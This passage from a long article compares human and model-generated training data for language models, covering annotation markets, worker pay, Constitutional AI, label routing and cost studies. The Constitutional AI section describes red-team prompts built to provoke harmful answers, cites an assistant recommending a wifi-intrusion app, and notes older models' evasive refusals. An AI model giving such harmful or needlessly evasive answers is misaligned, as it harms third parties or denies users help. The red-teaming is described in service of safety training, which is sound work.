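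Foody expects demand for specialised knowledge to keep compounding as models improve. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia, partly to win Chinese developers as customers. But the market depends on a few large buyers who could bring the work in-house. 茄子 also reports that some researchers expect agent environments to replace part of human feedback. Mercor projects that foundation-model companies will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

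High spending on human work shows that developers consider it worth buying, but not that spending the same money on synthetic data would have produced a worse model. Some of the money also pays for evaluation rather than training.

### Delay and disclosure

Oxford Languages, which sells human-curated data, concedes that such data is slow and expensive to produce and hard to scale. Delay is a particular problem for preference data, because the developer may keep training the model while annotators rank its answers. By the time the rankings arrive, they may reflect mistakes the model no longer makes.

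Outside annotators also have to see confidential material. Laboratories give their contractors unreleased model outputs, safety data, grading rubrics and roadmaps, according to Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*. This became a problem for Scale's customers in June 2025, when Meta, a competitor to many of them, bought 49% of the company and hired its chief executive. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year but pulled back, and OpenAI began winding down its work with the company. Scale's new chief, Jason Droege, replied that the company was still growing and expanding from labelling into applications, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025).

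A supplier can also leak data by accident. Attackers breached Mercor in March 2026, and Meta suspended its work with the company and reportedly had not resumed it by late July. A developer that generates its data on its own computers avoids this risk, though one that uses another company's model still has to send that company its prompts.

### Pay and working conditions

Pay for this work varies widely. Specialists such as programmers, lawyers and investment bankers can earn $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), though it describes even these workers as expendable. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each. That is less than an hour's pay at the $150 rate, so most of them must earn much less per hour or work very short days.

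Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes a Venezuelan worker in Colombia who earns 5 to 25 US cents a task. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller, spent whole days outlining wounds in photographs of dead people and says he had no mental health support. He is vice-president of an 800-member labour group in Nairobi that planned a code of conduct for the labelling platforms. Workers suing Scale in the United States describe similar distress from chatbot work. They say they had to talk with a chatbot about suicide and murder, and some also accuse Scale of failing to pay them or wrongly classing them as contractors.

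Scale declined to comment on the lawsuits. It told AFP, the agency behind the Dawn article, that it warns workers about sensitive topics and lets them stop a task at any time. It also said that it offers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline, and that its hourly rates match or exceed the local minimum wage.

Low pay is also common in the United States, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers with 15 longer interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. 23% had health insurance from their employer, and a quarter relied on public assistance. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and 160 people can't represent the whole workforce, especially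 specialists. Non-disclosure agreements protect developers' plans, but *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports that restrictive ones discourage workers from speaking out, which makes conditions harder to check.

Some of these conditions can also damage the data. In the same survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Among workers whose tasks came with a time estimate, more than half said the estimate was often too short to do the work accurately.

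## The case for dividing the work between people and models

Developers who divide the work accept much of the case for both human and synthetic data. They save human effort for what is scarce (principles, seed examples, hard judgments and audits) and have models produce most of the data. People may write principles for a model to apply, judge only the items a model is likely to get wrong, or verify a small set of labels that then guides a model in labeling a much larger set. Most of the evidence for this approach comes from preference data.

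### Principles that a model applies

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harm. They started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a model had written the rest.

The assistant answered each prompt, often harmfully. When a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then asked it to criticise its answer against a written principle, and it replied that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They then asked it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised the user against the idea. Each prompt went through four rounds of critique and revision, each using a random principle from a list of 16. The researchers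 fine-tuned a base model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones. The critiques were often inaccurate, and large models did about as well when they revised without a critique.

The next stage produced preference labels. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model chose between them according to a principle, such as which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The researchers used the probability $q$ that this model gave to answer A as the label. If $\Delta$ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the training loss is

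$$-q\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The loss is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta)=q$, so a label of 0.8 trains the reward model to prefer A by a moderate margin. Graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. The researchers added 135,296 comparisons in which people had picked the more helpful answer, trained one reward model on both sets, and used it for reinforcement learning.

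Crowdworkers then talked with the finished models and chose between their answers. They found the constitutional models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. The constitutional models also rarely dodged sensitive questions, which the older models often did.

Part of this advantage came from a change in instructions. The annotators behind the older models had picked the less harmful answer, which was often evasive. In the new test, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the more thoughtful of two equally harmless answers. New human labels collected under those instructions might have narrowed the gap, but they would have required another round of annotation, while rewriting a principle takes minutes. When some models became preachy and told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for", the researchers reworded the principles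 to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve.

Feedback from models has since become a default part of post-training. Lambert says that Anthropic uses Constitutional AI for its Claude models, but that few of the method's many extensions have been clear improvements. Anthropic has also built whole training datasets from its constitution. Model judges now usually explain their reasoning before they choose. Rubrics apply a similar idea to single prompts, and models can draft those too. In one published recipe, a model writes 7 to 20 weighted criteria from a science question and its reference answer.

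How specific the principles should be depends on their purpose. *C3AI* (2025) cites experiments in which a few general principles about the good of humanity produced a fairly harmless assistant, while specific ones gave finer control. The phone company would probably need both "Be fair to the customer" and "Never promise a refund".

### Sending the hard items to people

A human label adds nothing if the model would have given the same one. Suppose the phone company's judge compares 10,000 pairs of replies and gets 1,500 wrong, and the staff have time to check 1,000. If they check a random 1,000, they can expect to correct 150 mistakes. If the company can find a group of pairs where the judge is wrong 60% of the time, the staff can expect to correct 600 by checking 1,000 pairs from that group.

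It is hard to find that group without knowing the right answers. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) looked for labels that didn't fit the pattern of the others. They had GPT-4o label every pair in a dataset, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to score the same pairs. The labelled winner scores well above the loser when the label fits the general pattern; otherwise, the gap is small or the loser scores higher.

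The researchers sorted the pairs by this gap. They automatically reversed the labels of the pairs at the very bottom and sent the pairs just above those to people for labelling. They then trained the next reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the machine labels that fitted best. After several rounds, they used the last reward model to relabel the whole dataset.

On a set of Anthropic's conversations, the method raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for only 6% of the pairs. On a set of summaries of Reddit posts, it raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. Each human label improved accuracy about 16 times as much as a label on a random pair in the first dataset, and about five times as much in the second. Language models trained on the relabelled data did slightly better than models trained entirely on human labels,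 as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

However, the "human" labels in these experiments came from existing datasets, and the researchers had cleaned them first. They trained a reward model on the original labels and reversed those it disagreed with, 25% for the conversations and 20% for the summaries. This probably corrected many mistakes, since language models trained on the cleaned labels did better. It also made the labels more regular than those of live annotators would be, and so easier for another reward model to predict.

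*Hybrid Preferences*, a 2025 paper by Miranda and colleagues, applies routing to the dataset as a whole. According to Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, the method predicts how well a reward model would perform if trained on each candidate mix of human and model labels, then uses those predictions to choose which pairs people label. Miranda and colleagues tested the reward models directly and by using them to pick the best of several answers. They did not settle whether the gains would carry over to a language model trained with those labels.

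A stronger model can also judge the hard items. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes using DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to judge the pairs for which the scores of a reward model that takes less compute were most uncertain. This worked better than sending it random pairs. The paper suggests sending such pairs to human annotators too, but doesn't test this. If a strong judge is available, paying extra for a human label is worthwhile only where that judge is also likely to be wrong.

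### A small verified set that guides machine labels

Human labels can also serve as worked examples for the models that label the rest of the data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, nearly all containing model-written text. Fewer than 20 annotators verified a small share of the pairs over about nine months. For each pair, a model drafted notes on the type of task, how controversial it was and what a good answer would need. The annotators could search the web and consult leading models but had to make the final decision themselves.

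The team then worked in eight rounds. In each round it trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tested it on human-verified ones. For every mistake, a program retrieved eight similar unverified pairs. It also retrieved pairs similar to those the reward model had judged correctly, but fewer when the model was more confident. Several judge models were shown similar human-verified pairs, then voted on how to label the retrieved ones. If the phone company's reward model wrongly preferred a reply that promised a refund, the program would find more such replies, and the judges would see the staff's verdict on the first one before labelling the rest.

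Most of the 40 million pairs went through a final stage that involved no people. The team trained a second reward model only on human-verified pairs, then used it with the main reward model and the judges to decide which of the original labels to trust. 26 million pairs passed. Liu and colleagues say that people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, but their reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week implies only about 80,000 to 120,000. Either count is less than 2% of the final set.

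A reward model with 8 billion weights, trained on these pairs, averaged 85.8 points on seven public benchmarks. The best earlier open model had 70 billion weights and averaged 73.8. To measure what people had contributed, the team repeated the eight rounds on an early version of the data, this time without human guidance. The score reached 74.2, compared with 79.0 when people guided the process.

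The annotators also depended on models. In a smaller test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. Adding the model's notes increased the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and other models increased it to 3.2.

Better judges may need less of this guidance. When all the team's judge models voted on the benchmarks directly, they averaged 86.0, about the same as the trained reward model. Some of these judges were newer than those used in the early rounds, and the team couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models at scale.

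### Why blending does less than targeting

These results support targeted human effort, but not the broader claim that human and synthetic data work well together. In a further test, Xu and colleagues started RLTHF from a weaker labeller, GPT-4o mini. On the conversations, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. When the researchers added the same number of human labels without repeating them or removing doubtful machine labels, accuracy reached only 75.8%, compared with 75.7% with no human labels. The human labels made almost no difference when uncorrected machine labels far outnumbered them.

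Pooling whole datasets did not help. Liu and colleagues' reward model scored 68.9 when trained on all the popular public preference datasets together, and 69.4 when trained on the best one alone. Mixing human and synthetic data in proportion to spending also failed in a test with fixed budgets.

Targeting finds labels that break the pattern, so it can miss errors that the judge makes consistently. If the phone company's judge always prefers a warm apology, the reward model will learn that preference from thousands of consistent labels. Pairs in which the apology won will then look the most reliable in the dataset, and none of them will reach a person. A developer who uses routing therefore still needs to audit some items that look easy. Xu and colleagues have people check a small sample of the most confident labels, less than 0.1% of the data. If people often disagree with those labels, the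 developer has to fix the judge's instructions before continuing.

### Whose views the principles represent

The main objection to written principles is that they replace the views of many annotators with those of a few authors. Sixteen principles determined all 182,831 harmlessness labels in Constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the principles ad hoc for research, and say that a wider set of people should redevelop them and adapt them to where a model will be used. Human labels at least preserve some disagreement. If 30 of the phone company's 100 annotators find a cheerful reply insulting, their votes appear in the data, whereas the principle "Prefer the friendlier reply" would omit their view.

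Bai and colleagues reply that nobody can read tens of thousands of preference labels and work out their combined effect, even when a developer publishes them. A list of 16 principles is short enough for anyone to read and dispute. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes the same argument for using principles instead of what it calls the "opaque choices" of crowdworkers. Annotators also aren't a representative sample of the public. OpenAI, for example, chose its InstructGPT contractors partly because their rankings agreed with those of its researchers.

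The public can also help write the principles. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked members of the public to propose rules for a model's behaviour and vote on them. The researchers used the votes to select rules, grouped and reworded them by hand, and trained a model on the result. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, this model performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own principles. But this is a kind of majority rule, so a minority can lose the vote and have no influence on the labels.

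Publishing a principle doesn't show how a model will apply it. Two readers may agree that the better answer is the one a wise and polite person would give, and still disagree about which answer that is. In Constitutional AI, the judge model chooses the better answer 182,831 times. In 2025, *C3AI* noted that researchers had still not investigated how closely a trained model follows any particular principle in its constitution. A public list of principles lets people dispute the developer's intentions, but people still have to inspect the labels to see whether the judge model applied the principles as intended.

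Routing offers a way to bring poorly represented people back into the data. Ding and colleagues ask whose preferences most need a human label. A small model estimates the probability $p$ that a particular user prefers answer A, and three larger models give an average estimate $\mu$. The small model's expected squared error is then

$$\mu(1-p)^2+(1-\mu)p^2$$

If the small model predicts 0.9 and the larger ones predict 0.3, the error is 0.57, whereas if they all predict 0.9, the error is 0.09. The method buys human labels where this error is large. It can also give extra weight to users whose preferences the existing labels capture poorly, or to a group the developer specifies.

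With human labels for 20% of the comparisons, the method recovered 75% to 86% of the difference in predictive quality between training on model labels alone and training on true labels alone. Picking the comparisons on which the small model was most uncertain recovered 40% to 49%. The absolute gains were small, at 0.3 to 0.5 points out of 100 over the strongest rival method. Favouring one group also left fewer human labels for others. In one setting, doubling the weight of a tenth of the users gave them more than a third of the human labels. These figures all come from synthetic profiles with synthetic preferences. The method also improved the labels on OpinionQA, which draws on real people's answers to opinion surveys, but Ding and colleagues did not train a model on those labels.

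## What a fixed budget buys

How much a developer gets for its money depends on the price of an example from each source and on how much each additional example improves the model. Early comparisons gave people and models the same number of examples to label, which left out price. A 2026 comparison gave each source the same budget instead.

### The same number of labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) varied only the source of the labels. They started from datasets in which people had already compared 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and more than 40,000 pairs of answers each for helpful and for harmless conversation. Google's PaLM 2 Large labelled the same pairs. For each task, the researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the machine labels, and used each to train a small version of PaLM 2 by reinforcement learning.

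Human raters compared the resulting models with a baseline trained with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. For summaries, they preferred the model trained on machine labels to the baseline 71% of the time, and the model trained on human labels 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and raters split almost evenly when they compared the two trained models directly. Machine labels did better on harmlessness, with raters judging 88% of that model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 64% for the baseline.

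If a machine label is worth as much as a human one, the cheaper label is the better buy at any budget. Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling a pair of summaries with GPT-4 would cost 6 cents, including a second pass with the order of the summaries swapped. They estimated 67 cents for a human label, based on Google Cloud's rate of about 11 cents per 50 words and an average of 304 words to read. At those prices, labelling all 92,000 pairs would cost about $5,500 with a model and $62,000 with people.

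However, people had supplied the conversations and Reddit posts, so the experiment did not test what happens when a model also writes the prompts. Combining the two sets of labels brought no improvement over human labels alone.

### The same number of dollars

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared whole examples at matched cost. They trained three open base models with 7 to 8 billion weights (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) to answer helpfully and to summarise Reddit posts. They spent $100, $200, $300, $400 or $1,000 on preference pairs from one source. They also tried $13,000 of human data to see whether a much larger budget would let human labels catch up.

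The human pairs came from public datasets. For the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 wrote the conversations and posts using personas from Persona Hub, then wrote two answers to each. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, voted 32 times on which answer was better, with the order of the answers shuffled.

Each base model first learned to reproduce the preferred answers by supervised fine-tuning. Direct preference optimization then used both answers in each pair, minimising $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where

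$$\Delta=\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_0(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the model after fine-tuning, and $\beta$ controls how far training may move the model from $p_0$. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred answer $y_w$, relative to $p_0$, by more than that of the other answer $y_l$.

The researchers tested each trained model on 2,048 prompts. A third model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained model's answers with those that annotators had preferred in the original human datasets. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

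Banerjee and colleagues estimated the human price from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a study in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers. The crowdworkers cost at least $60,000 and produced about 39,000 examples, or 45,000 by the count of the public release, which is $1.33 to $1.54 each. Banerjee and colleagues used $1.30. A synthetic pair cost them $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation, so a human pair cost about 127 times as much for helpfulness and 67 times as much for summarisation. Lambert's figure is similar, with a model's label costing a hundredth as much as a human's or less.

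| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $200 | 153 | about 19,600 | about 10,300 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,000 | about 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Judging accounted for almost all of the cost of the synthetic data. The full helpfulness set cost $1,068.23, of which $1,052.67, or 98.5%, paid for the judge's votes. The other $15.56 paid for writing more than 200,000 candidate conversations, about half of which the filters later removed. For summaries, judging accounted for 99.4% of the cost.

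With one vote per pair instead of 32, the helpfulness set would have cost about $48, or less than a twentieth of a cent per pair. The labels would probably have been noisier, since the 32 votes also cancel out the judge's bias toward answers in a particular position. But more votes don't always improve the labels. When Lee and colleagues sampled 16 explanations from their judge and averaged the verdicts, its agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how random the sampling was.

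### Fast gains and slow gains

With the synthetic data, each model made most of its improvement in helpfulness in the first few hundred dollars of spending. Llama and Qwen then levelled off, while Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 tier. On summaries, most of the gain came from the first $100.

Banerjee and colleagues think data quality limited performance, since one small generator wrote every example and one judge labelled them all. After the first few thousand pairs, further ones may add little new, and continued training on them can do harm. They found an easily measured warning sign, the share of answers that stop mid-sentence. For Olmo on helpfulness, this rose from 5.5% to 17.5% as the win rate fell. A developer can count unfinished answers at every checkpoint and run a full evaluation when the number jumps. However, a steady count doesn't prove that more training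 is safe, and the sign is useless for models trained on human Reddit summaries, because those often lack a final full stop.

According to *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, the best way to spend a synthetic budget depends on how many generator requests the developer can afford for each seed. New answers to the existing prompts work best when there are few requests per seed, and new prompts work best when there are many. Banerjee and colleagues varied the amount of synthetic data but used one recipe throughout.

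Human data improved the models much more slowly as spending rose. The best human source for helpfulness was HelpSteer3, in which annotators followed explicit guidelines to compare assistants' answers. With up to $1,000 of this data, the models stayed close to their starting point. With $13,000 of it, Llama and Qwen beat their best results from synthetic data, but Olmo did not. The other human sources did worse, and one that inferred preferences from Reddit scores left every model below its starting point.

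On summaries, human data never caught up. Llama's win rate with $13,000 of human pairs was 59%, against a synthetic peak of 72%. Qwen behaved strangely, because it could already summarise before any training. A little human data made it worse, and it took thousands of pairs to recover:

| Human summary pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
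| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on a small dataset damages a skill the model already has, and that improving the skill takes more data. Olmo and Llama started with win rates near zero, so their scores could hardly fall. If the phone company trains its assistant only on a few hundred carefully written replies, the assistant could end up worse than before.

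Banerjee and colleagues say in their abstract that human data needs roughly two orders of magnitude more money than synthetic data, but in their conclusion they say more than one. The $13,000 human-data budget is 13 times the largest synthetic budget, 130 times the smallest, and 32 to 65 times the $200 to $400 at which synthetic data already did very well. Even these ratios may be too high, because the researchers tested no budget for human helpfulness data between $1,000 and $13,000. If HelpSteer3 overtakes the synthetic peak at $5,000, for example, the ratio to a $400 synthetic budget is about 12.

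The same tiers also allow a rough comparison by count, since $13,000 buys about 10,000 human pairs and $100 buys about as many synthetic helpfulness pairs. For Llama and Qwen, 10,000 human helpfulness pairs beat every quantity of synthetic pairs the researchers tried. So for these two models, a human pair was more useful than a synthetic one, but far less than 127 times as useful. On summaries, the synthetic pairs were both cheaper and better.

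### Splitting the budget

A developer might hope to get the fast start of synthetic data and the higher ceiling of human data by buying some of each. The difference in price makes this awkward. If a share $\alpha$ of the budget goes to human data, and a human and a synthetic example cost $c_h$ and $c_s$, the numbers of examples are in the ratio

$$\frac{n_h}{n_s}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{c_s}{c_h}$$

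A developer who spends 90% of a helpfulness data budget on human pairs still gets about 14 synthetic pairs for every human one. Banerjee and colleagues therefore tested splits of $13,000 that put between 95% and 99% of the money into human data. At 95%, the budget buys 9,500 human pairs and about 64,000 synthetic ones, so 13% of the pairs are human. At 99%, about 44% of the pairs are human.

The mixtures generally did worse than the better single source, and several did worse than both. On summarization, every Llama mixture won between 52% and 56% of comparisons, below the 59% from human data alone and the 72% from synthetic data alone. Qwen came closest to an exception on helpfulness. At some splits, one of its two runs slightly beat the best human-only result, but the average of the two did not. The researchers suspect that mixing dilutes the better source, and they recommend choosing one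 source.

This advice is too broad for the evidence. The human pairs in each mixture were a general sample, so many of them may have repeated what the synthetic pairs already taught. The mixtures did not test buying human labels only for the pairs a team's judge gets wrong, an approach that had good results in methods such as RLTHF. Banerjee and colleagues suggest testing small amounts of targeted human data next.

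### Weak points in the comparison

The 8-billion-weight generator is far weaker than the models that developers now use to write training data. Banerjee and colleagues accept that a better one might raise the synthetic ceiling, and judging by their accounts, trying one would be cheap. Generation cost $15.56, so a generator 20 times as expensive would have raised the total for the helpfulness set from $1,068 to about $1,364, and a human pair would still have cost 100 times as much as a synthetic one.

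The training settings worked against the small human sets. At every budget, the researchers made two passes through the data, with 16 examples per update to the weights. For $100, that meant about 10 updates in each stage of training with the 76 human pairs, and more than 1,200 with the 9,800 synthetic pairs. After only 10 updates, most of the models unsurprisingly performed about as they had before training. A developer with only 76 good examples would probably go over them more often, so the flat start of the human curve reflects the settings as much as the data.

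The comparison does not depend heavily on the estimated price of human pairs. Banerjee and colleagues redrew their curves for prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and saw the same pattern, and there is room for a much larger error in the estimate. 10,000 human pairs would cost $400 only if each cost 4 cents. Even at Lee and colleagues' 67 cents, they would cost $6,700.

The estimate is more likely to understate the cost of human data than to overstate it, because it comes from crowdworkers. A specialist who earns $150 an hour and spends ten minutes on a comparison costs $25 a pair, so $13,000 would buy only 520 pairs. Expert work is a large part of what frontier developers buy, and ddkang argues in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that it probably costs them more than the computing for their final training runs.

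Neither price includes the developer's own staff, who have to write the generator's instructions and build the filters for synthetic data, or write guidelines and train the annotators for human data. When the synthetic dataset costs $400, one day of an engineer's time may cost more than the data. Human data is free to the developer if somebody else has already paid for it. Every human dataset in the experiment is free to download, and the $1.30 is a plausible price for commissioning similar data.

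A more serious worry is that one language model, Qwen3-32B, labelled the synthetic pairs and another, gpt-oss-20b, scored the results. The two may share biases that people don't have, which would favour the synthetic data. Two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task and agreed with the scoring judge about as often as with each other, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. A bias towards long answers can't explain the helpfulness results, since the models trained on synthetic data wrote shorter answers (82 tokens on average) than those trained on HelpSteer3 (288).

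On summaries, however, the researchers told the judge that one which repeats itself, or runs longer than the post, should lose to a shorter and cleaner one. Untrained models wrote 469 tokens on average, models trained on human summaries 213, and models trained on synthetic ones 92. A model could therefore win many comparisons by learning to write one short summary and stop. This probably explains part of the near-zero starting points and of the sudden improvement for $100. Lee and colleagues' human raters had no such rule and found human and machine labels equally good for the same task, though that study used the same posts and summaries for both.

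### When a human example is worth its price

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, seem to contradict the advice to start with synthetic data alone. On eight datasets for question answering and fact verification (deciding whether evidence supports a claim), they kept the number of training examples fixed and gradually replaced the human ones with synthetic ones. Accuracy fell only slightly when they replaced up to 90% of the human examples, but severely when they replaced the last 10%.

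Adding as few as 125 human examples also improved models trained only on synthetic data. Ashok and May found that matching the gain from a little human data took at least ten times as many extra synthetic examples. At $1.30 each, 125 human examples cost about $163.

Ashok and May turn this into a price. If one more human example improves the model as much as $k$ more synthetic ones, the human example is the better buy when

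$$\frac{c_h}{c_s}<k$$

In one of their cases the break-even ratio is 73, so human annotation is the better purchase as long as a human example costs less than 73 times as much as a synthetic one. The price ratios in the two preference studies fall on both sides of that figure: about 11 in Lee and colleagues' estimate, 67 for Banerjee and colleagues' summaries and 127 for their helpfulness pairs. Nobody has measured $k$ for those tasks, so the comparison can't settle which source to buy, but it does show that a price ratio of 100 doesn't prove synthetic data is the better purchase.

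The results are compatible because $k$ changes as a dataset grows. When a developer has no data, $100 buys thousands of synthetic examples, which improve the model far more than the few dozen human examples the same money would buy. Once another thousand synthetic examples would add almost nothing, $k$ becomes very large, and a human example that improves the model at all is worth its price. Banerjee and colleagues mostly measured the effect of spending a whole budget on one source, while Ashok and May measured the effect of adding a few human examples to a synthetic set.

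This still doesn't explain why the $13,000 mixtures failed, since they contained thousands of human examples. The most likely reason is that the two teams scored their models differently. Ashok and May's human examples came from the same datasets as their tests, so even a few could teach the model how questions in that dataset are worded and where the line falls between supported and unsupported claims. When they tested models on other datasets, the last human examples no longer had an outsized effect. Banerjee and colleagues' judge scored answers on general quality and gave no credit for matching a particular group of annotators' habits. In their experiment, even human pairs from the same source as the helpfulness test did worse than HelpSteer3.

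The value of staff-written examples to the phone company depends on whether its staff follow conventions that a generator wouldn't produce on its own. If they always quote the tariff before they explain a charge, or count a late refund as a complaint rather than a billing query, 125 examples from the staff may be worth more than 16,000 synthetic ones at the same cost. If the company only wants clear and polite replies, the staff examples may add nothing.

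*Optimizing Cost-Efficiency with LLM-Generated Training Data for Conversational Semantic Frame Analysis* (Matta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same dependence on budget in a task with human-made labels, identifying the events in a conversation and the people and things involved. Across a wide range of budgets, the best mixture contained a larger share of model-generated data when the budget was smaller. With a large enough budget, adding model-generated data could make the results worse. Once a model supplied the labels, it hardly mattered whether people or a model wrote the conversations, so a developer on a small budget can save money by using a model for both.

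### Where synthetic gains stall

Synthetic data stopped helping after thousands of examples in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, but after about 100 in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, by Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026). They trained small models to classify short texts by sentiment, topic or intent in 11 languages, including Welsh, Telugu and Swahili, for which human-labelled examples are scarce. A version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights was given ten human examples from the dataset and wrote 200 new ones for each label.

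The researchers then fine-tuned a small multilingual model on between 10 and 400 examples from each source, repeating every run 20 times. Up to about 100 examples, the two sources gave similar accuracy. Beyond that, accuracy kept rising with human examples but began to stall with synthetic ones. At 400 examples, accuracy was higher with human data by up to 10 percentage points in the languages with few or moderate resources, and by up to 5 in English and German.

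With as few as 50 synthetic examples, the small models still classified texts better on average than the much larger generator did when asked directly. For a company that wants to sort Welsh complaints by topic and has only ten labelled examples, that is a good result for almost no money. But the company can't assume that 4,000 synthetic labels would be as good as 400 human ones.

Fine-tuning on synthetic examples also failed more often. In some runs the model did worse than random guessing, and its accuracy depended heavily on settings such as the learning rate. The price per example doesn't include the extra training runs a developer has to pay for to find settings that work.

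Pecher and colleagues attribute the stall to a lack of variety in the generated text. They took no special steps to make the examples differ, whereas Banerjee and colleagues gave their generator a different persona for each conversation. Better prompting might therefore delay the stall considerably. How far depends on whether a generator can produce the full range of what people write.

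## Whether model-written data covers what people do

By default, a model's samples vary much less than real messages do. *SimpleStrat*, a method for making model output more varied, gives the example of a model that picks rock 99 times in 100 when playing rock, paper, scissors. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models trained to follow instructions can describe an even distribution, but when asked to sample from it, they pick the same option more than 94% of the time. If a phone company asks a model for 1,000 complaints one at a time, it may get the same few over and over.

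### Why sampled text is typical

A base model spreads its probability over many possible answers, and post-training narrows the spread. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked successive versions of Tülu 3, a model with 70 billion parameters, to continue poems. They measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between the embeddings of answers to the same prompt. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after direct preference optimization.

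Zhang and colleagues blame part of this on human judgments. People tend to like familiar text, which is easier to read and feels more true, and the researchers call this tendency typicality bias. They tested for it in HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated answers for correctness and for overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, annotators tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer that a base model considered more probable. The researchers therefore write the reward as

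$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises this reward, minus a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the base model. The best solution is

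$$p^*(y\mid x)\propto e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}\;p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

When several answers are equally good, the exponential term is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on the base model's probabilities raised to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$. Suppose the base model assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three equally good openings for a complaint. If the power is 5, the trained model assigns them about 92%, 7% and 1%.

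This can't be the whole explanation, because Tülu lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning, before it was trained on any preference data. Other models may differ. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. It also cites researchers who traced one open model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

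If Zhang and colleagues are right, human-collected preference data is part of why synthetic data is narrow, and collecting more of the same kind of judgments would not fix that.

### Similar answers from different models

Using several generators may add little variety, because different models often give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real users and sampled 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 of the models wrote metaphors about time, their answers formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

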